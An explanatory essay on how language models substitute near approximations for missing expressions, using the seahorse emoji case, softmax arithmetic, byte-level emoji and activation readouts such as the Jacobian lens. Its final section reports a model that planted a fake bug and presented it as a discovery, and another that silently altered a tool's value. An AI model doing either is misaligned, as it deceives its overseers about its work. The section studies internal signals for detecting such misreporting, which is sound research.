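# Checking a language model's output against the meaning it intended

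## The proposal and the failure it is meant to catch

A large language model writes text in small pieces, choosing each from a fixed list. Sometimes no combination of those pieces expresses what is needed. The model may then write the closest thing available and present it as the real one. This error, called nearest-approximation substitution, is easy to miss because the result looks like an ordinary answer. One proposed remedy is to compare the output with the user's request, or with what the model's internal state represented just before writing, and to act when they differ.

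The best-known case is the seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that gives every character and emoji its code, has never had one. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), the last serious proposal dates from 2018, and Unicode declined it. For the September 2026 release, Broni's *Classic Noto Color Emoji Lives On As Google Debuts Emoji 18.0 Support* (2026) lists nine new emoji, including a pickle and a lighthouse but no seahorse. Many people nevertheless remember having a seahorse emoji on their phones.

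In 2025 users started asking chatbots whether a seahorse emoji existed. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* collects some of the replies. GPT-5, the OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, answered yes and showed a tropical fish, then several other sea animals. It later announced the "official seahorse emoji", showed a unicorn, and immediately took it back. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 showed a unicorn and then a wave, apologised, and still maintained that the standard set contained a seahorse. Google's AI Mode correctly replied that no such emoji exists, and heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI also answered correctly.

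The bad replies contain two different errors. The first is a false statement about the world, "There is a seahorse emoji." Theia Vogel, an AI researcher who analysed the case in 2025, suggests that models may have absorbed this belief from people who misremember, or may have generalised from the many other sea animals in Unicode (quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, 2025). The second error is the substitution, showing a unicorn as the seahorse.

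GPT-5's self-corrections make the substitution easy to spot, but it can be less obvious. In its *AI Roundtable Debate*, the software company Opper asked six newer models for a message with a seahorse emoji. Kimi K2.5 wrote a squid in brackets after the words "seahorse emoji" and added that this satisfied the user's requirement, without marking the squid as a stand-in. This single run on a vendor's site is evidence that the error still occurs, but it doesn't show how often.

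### How a model gets from a meaning to a token

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into fragments. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives the example of "dissonances", which Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into "dis", "son" and "ances". The fragment "son" is unrelated in meaning to the word "son". An emoji may take one token or several.

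For each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A stack of layers updates this vector one after another, and each layer can also draw on the vectors of earlier positions. After the last update the vector goes to the output layer, also called the unembedding or lm_head. As the tutorial *The logit lens* explains, the output layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the prediction for the next token. If $h$ is the final vector and $w_i$ is the row of the matrix that belongs to token $i$, the raw score of that token, its logit, is

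$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with that token as part of the input. GPT-5 could write "oops" after a unicorn because the unicorn was by then part of its input.

Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so some token always comes out, even when all of them fit badly. Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Suppose the candidates are a horse, a fish and a dolphin, with logits of 5, 3 and 0. Their probabilities are about 88, 12 and 0.6 percent, and they stay exactly the same if every logit is lowered by 3. Candidates that all fit badly can therefore get the same probabilities as a set that includes a good match.

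Brian Huang's explanation of the seahorse case, quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), is consistent with this account. Huang says the model builds a final vector that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji", the output layer compares that vector with every token, and the closest one is a fish.

### One sentence in an essay

Sebastian Spicker's blog essay *The Model Has No Seahorse* (March 2026) treats the emoji as one instance of a wider fault. Models, in Spicker's view, confuse knowing that something exists with being able to express it. Spicker calls this the vocabulary completeness assumption and illustrates it with a translator who meets a newly coined French word with no English equivalent. A careful translator offers the nearest English word and points out that it is an approximation, while a careless one presents it as exact, so the reader never learns of the gap.

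The proposal comes near the end, in a list of things future systems might use. One item is output-side verification that "compares what was generated against what was requested at a representational ...". Spicker gives no design or experiment for this and leaves open which representation the check should use, how it should measure a difference, and what should happen once it finds one.

The same sentence names two alternatives. One is better vocabulary coverage, which helps where a suitable character exists but the model has not learned it. This is probably the case with the new pickle emoji for any model trained on data from before September 2026, when there was only a cucumber emoji. Wider coverage does not help with the seahorse. Many current models have tokens for single bytes and can use them to write any Unicode character, even one without its own token, so for these models the missing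 token is not the obstacle Spicker takes it to be. They cannot write a seahorse emoji because Unicode has never assigned one, so no sequence of bytes displays it.

The other alternative is explicit metadata about the vocabulary, in a table that the model could query before answering. This should work well for emoji, since Unicode publishes the full list. It would not help the translator, because nobody keeps a list of all the meanings that English has no word for. A check on the finished output needs no such list, which is the main reason to take a one-line proposal seriously.

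### Requested, intended and emitted

Spicker writes of comparing the output with what the user requested, but most of the essay concerns what the model was about to write, which can differ from the request. The requested meaning is what the user asked for, as expressed in the prompt. The intended meaning is what the model's internal state represents as the thing to say, before any text appears. ("Intended" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether models have wishes.) The emitted text is what the user sees.

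If Spicker is right about the seahorse case, the model's intention matches the user's request, but its output doesn't. The user asks for a seahorse and the model's internal state represents a seahorse, but the model outputs a horse.

A user might ask a model to translate the German word *Gift*, which means "poison", into English. If the model misreads it as the English word "gift", it will represent the meaning "present" and write "present". The output then matches the meaning the model intended, but the translation is wrong.

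In the remaining combination, the output is right but the intention is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a plain horse emoji halfway through a conversation about seahorses, and the model's internal state still represents a seahorse. There is no seahorse emoji, so the output layer produces a horse, which is what the user asked for.

A check against either the request or the intention would catch the missing seahorse. The check against the intention would miss the mistranslated *Gift* and wrongly flag the lucky horse, while the check against the request would get both right. On these examples, the request looks like the better standard. It is also easier to apply, since a person or a second program needs only the prompt and the reply.

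A request like "Explain this contract to me" determines the subject of a reply but hardly any of its words. If the reply needs a particular legal term on the second page and the model writes a near synonym instead, nobody can detect the substitution from the prompt. The model's intention, if anyone can read it, would be there to check against at every word. Reading it requires access to the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs, and outsiders have that access only for models whose weights are public.

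The two checks can also effectively become one. If the same model interprets the request for the checker, it may misread *Gift* again, and the output will then pass because it matches the model's own mistake.

Both checks differ from fact-checking, which compares a statement with the world. Suppose a user asks when a treaty took effect, the model's internal state represents 1912, and the model writes 1912. The reply is the kind of thing the user requested and matches what the model intended, so it passes both checks even if the treaty took effect in 1913. Conversely, fact-checking would miss a squid at the end of a friendly message, because the squid makes no factual claim.

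Spicker sharply distinguishes faults of knowledge from faults of output. According to the essay, an invented citation is a fault of knowledge, and the right kind of remedy is better training data or retrieval (letting the model look things up in outside documents). In the seahorse case, the model's knowledge is correct but the output channel is at fault, so more facts will not help.

The seahorse emoji is a mixed case, in which a false belief leads the model to attempt the emoji and the output layer then makes the substitution. A model that opens with "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji!" has a fact wrong, and supplying the fact seems to make a difference. In another of Opper's debates, over whose seahorse emoji is best, models praised details of designs that have never existed, including the spikes on the crown. Then Sonar Pro cited search results showing that Unicode has no seahorse. Claude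 Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 withdrew what they had written, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast kept defending their imaginary designs. The translator's problem is a purer example because it involves no false belief.

### Three claims that evidence can test

The essay's diagnosis depends on the model's intention being right. Spicker holds that by the late layers the model has built something that functions as a representation of "seahorse + emoji", and that only the last step fails. The evidence is Vogel's analysis with the logit lens, a technique that applies the output layer to the vectors of earlier layers to see which tokens score highest there. nostalgebraist (2020), who introduced the technique in *interpreting GPT*, cautioned that it reveals only some of the information in those vectors. A vector that scores high for seahorse-like and emoji-like tokens might also represent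 either a specific thing to say or just a topic and a format, as it could in the middle of any sentence about seahorse emoji. A checker would have to distinguish the two. If no method can read the intention reliably, an intention check has nothing to compare the text with.

Spicker also claims that the geometry of the final layer carries a signal about how good the approximation is, and that the output step discards it. A richer output step would label each token as exact or approximate, or return nothing when no token fits. Softmax does discard the overall level of the logits, which gives the claim some support, but this doesn't show that the level indicates fit. On that point Spicker reports no measurement and cites only the 2020 logit lens post, which came out five years before Vogel's analysis. A proper test would take many emoji that exist and many that do not, and check whether the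 final vectors alone can separate them. Spicker's related claim, that the output comes with the same confidence whether the match is exact or approximate, needs a separate test, because a poor match might spread the probability over a horse, a fish and a dolphin, and some of the signal would then survive softmax.

The case for a separate checker relies most on Spicker's claim that the gap "leaves no trace that the model can inspect". This is nearly true at the moment of output, because a standard model's final vector feeds only the output layer. One step later, however, the emitted token is part of the input, and the model can also use what its layers computed at earlier positions, which may retain part of the intended meaning.

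GPT-5's "oops, no wait" suggests that the model detected a mismatch. Spicker attributes such corrections to world knowledge (a dolphin is not a seahorse) and argues that they are unreliable because the model never reaches "there is no such token" and so keeps trying. Models often did keep trying, but in the session heise describes, ChatGPT eventually reached the right answer and suggested combining emoji instead.

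A transcript doesn't show what the model compared the unicorn with. It could have been the word "seahorse" in the prompt or a stored intention. Experiments on models' internals offer some evidence, but so far the results differ between models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that introspection effects Jack Lindsey had reported in Anthropic's Claude models did not appear in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If some models do make the comparison internally, developers might train them to act on it, which would leave less for an outside checker to do.

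## How the output layer replaces a missing expression with a near one

Most of what outsiders know about what happens inside a model during the seahorse error comes from Theia Vogel's logit lens analysis in the blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Spicker lists the models in the post as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3, while duncan.dev lists GPT-5 and Claude for the same post. The logit lens requires access to a model's activations, and of these models only Llama 3 has public weights, so the layer-by-layer evidence almost certainly comes from Llama. The claim that the same mechanism operates in GPT-5 and Claude is an inference from their similar behaviour.

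A Hacker News commenter, restating Vogel's argument, explains the "seahorse + emoji" state as the result of the model's middle layers combining a word with an emoji marker. Combining "horse" with the marker leads to a real horse emoji, and the same process works for other emoji. The model can combine "Kilimanjaro" with the marker just as easily. Whether the emoji exists matters only when the output layer has to turn the result into a token.

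The output layer then picks what Spicker calls the nearest token, which is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the final vector. A token with a long vector can therefore outscore one that is closer in distance.

Spicker also suggests that each model has its own fallback, because training data and tokenization give each a different set of nearby expressions. That may be part of the explanation, but the preceding text and random sampling evidently matter too, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b offered a seal in one reply and kept returning to a dolphin in another.

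It is unclear how far this account is proved. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the logit lens shows what information an activation contains, which may not be the information the model uses. Researchers could get stronger evidence from an intervention, such as subtracting the sea-related part of the vector and checking whether the model outputs a horse instead of a fish.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

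A toy model with coordinates (sea, horse, emoji) and a vocabulary of three tokens shows how the replacement works. In state A the model is about to write a horse emoji, and in state B a seahorse emoji.

| Token | Vector | Logit in state A, (0, 5, 5) | Logit in state B, (3, 8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 10 | 16 |
| fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 11 |
| the word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 11 |

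In both states the horse emoji leads each rival by 5, so its probability is the same:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-5}} \approx 0.987$$

The horse emoji gets a probability of 98.7 percent both when it is exactly right and when it is a substitute. If the vocabulary also had a seahorse emoji at (1, 1, 1), that token would score 19 in state B and get about 95 percent.

The two figures agree because state B is state A plus (3, 3, 3). Every token's coordinates add up to 2, so the addition raises every logit by 6, which leaves the softmax output the same. The vector (3, 3, 3) points exactly towards the missing seahorse emoji, so in this toy example, moving the state further in that direction doesn't change the output probabilities.

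That result depends partly on the numbers chosen. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and there is no reason to expect them all to score equally along the seahorse direction. In the toy example, the state (5, 5, 5) is equally sea, horse and emoji, so all three tokens score 10 and each gets 33 percent. The same missing emoji can therefore lead to a high probability for horse or a three-way tie, depending on how far the state leans towards "horse".

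Real models also normalize the final vector before the output layer, rescaling every vector to roughly the same length. State A has length √50, about 7.07, and state B has length √137, about 11.70. Shrinking B to the length of A multiplies it by 0.604 and gives (1.81, 4.83, 4.83). The horse emoji now scores 9.67 and the other two tokens score 6.65 each. Its lead has fallen from 5 to about 3, and its probability has fallen to about 91 percent.

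Spicker writes that the output comes "with the same confidence either way". In the toy example, this is exactly true before normalization but not after it. Measurements would be needed to tell whether it holds for a real model, and the answer may differ between missing expressions. A drop from 98.7 to 91 percent would also be hard to interpret in a single reply, since a model may well give 91 percent to a correct word when a synonym would work equally well.

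### Emoji made of several pieces

The toy example gives each emoji one token. Many models instead write at least some emoji as a series of byte tokens, and this difference matters more than the short explanations of the seahorse case suggest.

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, an animal emoji typically takes four bytes:

| Emoji | Bytes |
|---|---|
| horse face | F0 9F 90 B4 |
| tropical fish | F0 9F 90 A0 |
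| dolphin | F0 9F 90 AC |
| octopus | F0 9F 90 99 |
| unicorn | F0 9F A6 84 |

Suppose a model has one token for the byte sequence F0 9F 90 and separate tokens for the last byte. A state that represents "seahorse + emoji" can strongly favour the three-byte token, which begins 64 emoji, nearly all of them animals. Choosing that token limits the output to those emoji, but the model doesn't substitute a particular one for the seahorse until it chooses the last byte.

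By then, each of the 64 possible last bytes completes a real emoji, but none completes a seahorse. The model can no longer give the right answer, "there is no such emoji", without leaving a broken character behind.

The probability of the whole emoji is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If the first piece gets 99 percent and the last byte is split 50, 30 and 20 between horse, fish and dolphin, the horse ends up with about 50 percent. Anyone who looked only at the first piece would see near-certainty, so a test of Spicker's claim about confidence has to include the probability of the last byte.

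Byte tokens also complicate the idea that the output layer picks the token closest in meaning. The byte A0 occurs in many unrelated characters, so its output vector can't simply stand for "fish", and earlier layers must work out which byte would complete the fish character. So the model makes part of the substitution in those layers, after it has written the first piece of the character, and the output layer only carries it out.

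According to Spicker, Vogel documented replies containing something like a box or a question mark. Bytes may also explain these symbols, because devices draw them when they receive an incomplete byte sequence or a code that has no character, and a model that assembles an emoji from bytes can easily produce either. Spicker reads the symbols "as if the model has internally noted a gap", but the byte explanation is simpler.

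### Why the model objects and tries again

SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a small public test, put questions about the seahorse emoji to six models, ten times each, and published some of the replies. In one, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered yes and showed a unicorn. It then wrote that this was a unicorn, and went on to offer and reject a horse face and then an octopus. Next it produced a horse face joined to a male sign by an invisible connecting character. Unicode builds some emoji from others this way, but it defines no such combination for a seahorse. Finally, Kimi wrote that no standalone seahorse emoji exists, and immediately added that a 2023 update had introduced one as a joined sequence.

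Once the unicorn is part of the input, the model processes a sentence that introduces a seahorse but shows a unicorn. In human writing, such a mistake is most likely to be followed by a correction, so the model writes one. But the correction usually introduces the seahorse again ("The actual seahorse emoji is"), which recreates the state that produced the unicorn. The model then outputs another animal, and the cycle repeats.

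*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence of what the objection looks like inside a model. It identifies a direction in the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and R1-32B, that is linked to noticing errors. When the researchers added more of this direction to the activations, a technique called steering, the models detected more errors in two sets of flawed solutions. When the direction is passed through the output layer, tokens such as "Wait" and "Nope" score highly, as do Chinese words meaning "but". Kimi's corrections also begin with "Wait". The experiments used reasoning mistakes, not emoji, so the connection to Kimi's corrections is plausible but untested.

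Spicker thinks each rejected emoji pushes the model away from repeating it. Kimi's reply fits this explanation, since it never offered the same symbol twice in quite the same form, but the dolphin reply from gpt-oss-20b does not. In its reasoning text, gpt-oss-20b identified the symbol as a dolphin, rejected it, and proposed it again dozens of times, while writing that it was stuck. Evidently, rejecting a candidate does not always lower its score enough for another to win. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, published a long reply in late 2025 in which a model added horses to waves, announced success several times, and gave the emoji's code as U+1F9AB, which is the code for the beaver.

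Reasoning before the reply can end the loop early, because the model can make and discard attempts out of the user's sight. A Hacker News commenter reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 took nearly two minutes and then correctly answered no, although the dolphin example shows that reasoning can get stuck too. Reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's complete replies and adjust it accordingly, can also end the loop early. Another commenter argued that a model trained only to predict human text is never trained on its own outputs, so it can't learn that it represents some things it cannot write, whereas reinforcement learning does expose it to those outputs. This is a reasonable conjecture, but neither commenter had an experiment to support it.

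### False belief or missing expression

The output step explains why a model that is about to write a seahorse emoji writes a unicorn instead. It doesn't explain the earlier false belief that a seahorse emoji exists, which may account for most of the error.

A second gpt-oss-20b reply supports this reading. The model presented a table about the emoji that listed the official name SEAHORSE, the code U+1F99B (which belongs to the hippopotamus), a release in Unicode 13.0 in 2020, and a description of the design on Apple, Google and Windows devices. A missing token can't explain any of these claims, because the model had every token it needed to write that no such emoji exists.

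In another SeahorseBench release, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 answered that Unicode has no dedicated seahorse emoji and named the fish emoji as the closest. Like Kimi, it had no seahorse emoji available to write. A missing expression is therefore not enough to cause the error, and the model must also head towards writing it. Mistral Small made the error and then corrected it. It answered yes and showed a unicorn, then wrote that this was technically a unicorn and that the standard set has no seahorse.

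Spicker attributes the error to the output channel, arguing that the model knows what seahorses are, what emoji are, and that many animals have an emoji. All of that is true, but the mistake is to conclude from it that seahorses have one too. Spicker adds that the model is not really uncertain about whether the emoji exists, which may be right, but the model could still be wrong.

Search results helped three models in Opper's debate, but if one Hacker News commenter's account is accurate, a model can explain a false belief and fall back into it in the same reply. The commenter asked ChatGPT why language models think there is a seahorse emoji. ChatGPT gave a sensible explanation, then added as a "fun fact" that Unicode does have one, and went into the usual loop.

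An experiment could separate the effect of the output step from that of the model's belief that a seahorse emoji exists. The experimenter would choose a model that reliably denies the emoji exists and start its reply with "Here is the seahorse emoji:" as a prefill, which is text that someone else supplies and the model continues as its own. If the model then writes a horse emoji without comment, the output step can produce the substitution without the belief. If it writes "actually, there isn't one", the substitution depended mostly on the belief.

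Models often make the factual kind of error, even when nothing is hard to express. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 names for things that do not exist. Some are altered technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made from "nuclear chemistry". Others are invented events or titles, such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept a name only if it never occurred in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models either whether the thing existed or a question that assumed it did, such as what it means or when it began. A separate model judged whether each reply abstained, and every reply that didn't counted as a hallucination.

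Across six widely used models of modest size, the hallucination rate was 16.2 percent when they were asked whether the thing exists and 33.4 percent when they were asked what it means. Rates varied widely by model, with Llama 3.1 8B hallucinating in 7.3 percent of cases overall and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3 percent. Jung and Gonen also tested larger models and reasoning models on parts of the set, and these often failed to abstain too.

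This measure is strict, because a model that works out a plausible meaning for "pericline circuit" from its two words counts as hallucinating, even though a person might do the same. But that strictness doesn't easily explain why the hallucination rate doubles between the two kinds of question. The same difference should make "Send me a seahorse emoji" more likely to cause an error than "Is there a seahorse emoji?", because the first assumes the emoji exists.

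Even the neutral question about the seahorse emoji often got a yes. The seahorse is probably harder than a typical item in the benchmark because many people online insist that they remember the emoji, whereas the benchmark's invented names have no written history.

A check against the model's intended meaning would pass an answer about "entermolecule chemistry" or an invented software package name, as it would the wrong treaty date, because the output matches what the model represents.

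### Which other cases are the same failure

Spicker also discusses "ununderstandable", a rare but regularly formed English word. In a Reddit thread the essay cites, users reported that models denied it was a word, confused it with "misunderstandable" or "incomprehensible", or used it awkwardly. Spicker treats this as another form of the seahorse failure, because the word probably has no token of its own.

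But a model can write a word that has no token of its own by spelling it out of fragments. It does so with "dissonances", and *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found signs that models internally treat such sequences of fragments as single words. The Reddit users mostly describe a factual error in the opposite direction, in which the model denies something real. It would be the same kind of substitution only if the model represented "ununderstandable", wrote "incomprehensible", and presented that as the word the user asked for, and even then the model could have written the exact word.

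Reducing one of the two factual errors may increase the other. Jung and Gonen found that models which abstain more often on invented names also tend to abstain more on real ones. Training a model to doubt that a seahorse emoji exists could make it more likely to deny that "ununderstandable" is a word.

Spicker extends the diagnosis to newly coined terms and specialist symbols. A model can encounter a term coined after its training only in the prompt or a search, so it can copy the spelling from there. The diagnosis fits much better for a symbol that exists only as a drawing in a company's manuals, because the model may have read descriptions of the symbol but no sequence of bytes will display it.

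Models cannot repeat some strings. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison describes a test that gave two DeepSeek models one token at a time, with the instruction to repeat it and write nothing else. The models sometimes took the token " Nameeee" for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. This looks like a misreading. If the model never represented the right string, its output may match what it intended, as with the mistranslated *Gift*.

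A rarer kind of token does fail at the output. *a mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* calls such tokens unspeakable and gives a way to identify them. Suppose a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors:

$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_j w_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_j = 1$$

Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, whatever the final vector is, and an average can never exceed the largest number that goes into it. In the toy vocabulary, a fourth token at (½, ½, 1) would lie midway between the horse and the fish, so one of those two would always score at least as high. For a real model, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can search for a final vector that gives a particular token a higher logit than every other token. If none exists, the token can never have the highest logit alone,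 although a random draw might still pick it.

In this case the token exists but the model can't select it, whereas the seahorse emoji doesn't exist at all. The result could look the same to a user, because the model outputs something close instead. But the model may still be able to produce the intended string, since it can often spell it with smaller tokens.

Forced choice is the case most similar to the seahorse emoji, and it matters far more in practice. Many programs require a model to answer from a fixed list. Willison (2026) reports in *Gemini Decisions API* that Google has joined OpenAI and a service called Jev in selling "decision models", which answer yes or no, choose from a set of options, or score something against a rubric. Willison doesn't describe how they work internally. A common way to force a choice is to remove every token that isn't on the list and use softmax to distribute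 the probability among the rest.

Suppose a company sorts complaints into "billing", "delivery" and "returns", and a customer writes that a stranger has seen their address. If the model could use any label, it might give 97 percent probability to "privacy", 2 percent to "billing", 0.6 percent to "delivery" and 0.4 percent to "returns". When it is restricted to the company's three labels, "billing" rises to 67 percent, and the program files the complaint there as though that were the model's unrestricted choice. If the list had only one label, that label would get 100 percent for any complaint.

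This nearest-approximation substitution does not require a false belief that the list contains "privacy", and more facts about the world would not change the answer. It is also easier to study than the seahorse case. The free probabilities exist before the program removes anything, so a developer can record that 97 percent of the probability went to answers the list does not allow. No token or sequence of tokens represents a seahorse emoji, so there is no comparable probability to record.

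### The emoji and the models in late 2026

Unicode still has no seahorse emoji. In *ESR Report for UTC #185 (2025Q4)*, Daniel (2025) recommended on behalf of Unicode's emoji group that the September 2026 release drop an apple core emoji from its list. A model that learned from the earlier list might now treat the apple core emoji as real, which would make it a good second test case because it is less famous than the seahorse.

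Unicode could still add a seahorse emoji. The Unicode Consortium does not reconsider an emoji within four years of declining it, but it declined the seahorse in 2018, so that period has passed. If a future version includes one, models trained before then will be wrong when they output that no seahorse emoji exists.

A seahorse symbol once existed outside Unicode. *Long time no sea* (2026) traces one to a Toshiba word processor from 1988, where it takes the dragon's place among the zodiac animals. The Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". The machine is so obscure that it is unlikely to be the source of the seahorse people remember seeing on their phones.

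The most recent replies come from Opper's debates. None is from a model released in the second half of 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest models still make the error. Testing them would cost very little, since SeahorseBench cost about eight cents for 60 replies from six models and the 300 judge calls that scored them. A useful new run would give each model the neutral question and the request that presupposes the emoji separately, and would count a false "yes" and an unmarked substitute as different errors.

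## Reading the intended meaning from a model's activations

Checking a model's output against its intended meaning requires a readout, a method that turns one of the model's internal vectors, usually several thousand numbers long, into words or scores. Many readouts partly predict the model's next token. The more a readout does this, the less useful it is for this check, because it will agree with the output even when the output is a substitute for what the model intended.

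### Applying the output layer early

The logit lens, which Vogel used on the seahorse case, is the simplest readout. For the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, its formula is

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

where $W_U$ is the output layer's matrix and "norm" is the rescaling just before it. The method needs no training, but it assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same directions as the last one. This is roughly true of late layers and much less true of early ones.

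*J-Space* (2026), an article on the website Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and continuing it sensibly requires identifying the animal as a spider. In the lower layers, the logit lens shows only continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

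The tuned lens, from 2023, tries to correct for the change of directions between layers. For each layer, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed offset $b_\ell$ so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output, which is a fault when the lens is used to check that output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. One prompt had the answer "red" and required the model to think of Mars first. The tuned lens gave "red" from a little over a third of the way through the model, and Mars never reached the top of its list. In the early layers, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the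 offset, which is the same for every input. If a model means a seahorse but ends up writing a horse, a tuned lens will probably show the horse as soon as that output is predictable.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different readout, the Jacobian lens. It measures which words a small change in the activation vector would make the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text, averaged over many unrelated texts.

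Take one text and the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Changing one of its numbers slightly also changes the final vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier one. The researchers computed this table for a thousand texts of 128 tokens each and averaged over texts and positions:

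$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the output layer as usual:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, given by its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector points in that direction or move the vector along it.

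The averaging matters because a representation's effect in a single text combines its general tendency with uses specific to that text. In a sentence about legs, the representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely, but in most other texts it doesn't. Over a thousand texts, such specific uses should largely cancel, leaving the general tendency to make the model say "spider".

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, explains why using the Jacobian works better than the tuned lens. A trained map like the tuned lens learns what the model will probably be processing by the last layer. If the model is now processing "basketball", the map therefore picks up every association computed between now and then. The Jacobian describes an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off those further steps, so its readout stays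 closer to what the vector contains at that moment.

On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* found "spiders" at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens, several layers before the logit lens showed the animal. To test whether a model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar prompt about the number of legs and swapped the vector's component along "spider" for one along "ant". This changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

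On all six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than the other two lenses, though on two sets it was only slightly better than the logit lens. At some positions, the researchers could not make sense of the top tokens, and they did not measure how often this happens.

### Which layer to read

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, so layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it shows abstract concepts that often persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the token the model is about to write.

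One of their experiments shows all of this at a single position. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and read the vector at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly". The top token was "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the next piece of the word, in the final layers.

A readout from those final layers matches the output whether or not the output is what the model intended. If the model intends a seahorse but is about to write a horse, the late readout is also a horse, so the check passes despite the error.

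Reading earlier creates the opposite problem, false alarms. "Orange" was at the top of the list, but the model was not going to write it and copied the sentence perfectly. A check that compared "orange" with "crookedly" would wrongly report an error.

Another experiment suggests where to look between these extremes. The researchers described France without naming it, and asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to write "France" in both tasks. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the naming task, but in the other task the model wrote "France" by mistake about five times as often. So the model needs the direction in the earlier layers to avoid saying "France", while in the later layers the direction works more like a decision to say it. The late part of the middle band therefore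 looks best for checking intention.

A check can also use activations from an earlier position instead of an earlier layer. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model wrote "Prepared". The match with the end of the line is nontrivial because several other words come in between. For an emoji, the natural position is just before its first token, because once a model has written the first bytes, the lens may show little more than which byte comes next.

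These layer numbers may not carry over to other models. Gurnee and colleagues located the boundaries using statistics from their own lens, and they say they lack a principled definition of where the last stage begins. The reviewer's team repeated part of the analysis on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found a less clean division, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

### Words that comment on the output

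Some words the Jacobian lens shows are comments on the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. The token "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after "Option A" or "Option B", much more strongly than when they prefilled the preferred option or a factual error.

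The reply itself seldom showed any objection. In 88 percent of cases, Claude argued for the option it had previously rejected. When the prefill was a factual error or an implausible preference attributed to another person, Claude argued for the prefill only 3 percent of the time.

Other cases come closer to a silent substitution. In one, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong value, and the model reported the correct one without mentioning the change. The word "secret" appeared in the readout right after the wrong value arrived. In another session, the model failed to find a bug, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the readout at the verb "add", before the model had written any such word.

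Such words could help with the missing emoji because they are ordinary tokens. The lens has no direction for a seahorse emoji, but it has directions for "fake" and "BUT". If these words appear when a model writes a horse emoji in place of a seahorse, but not when the user wanted a horse, a check could use them without reading the intended meaning.

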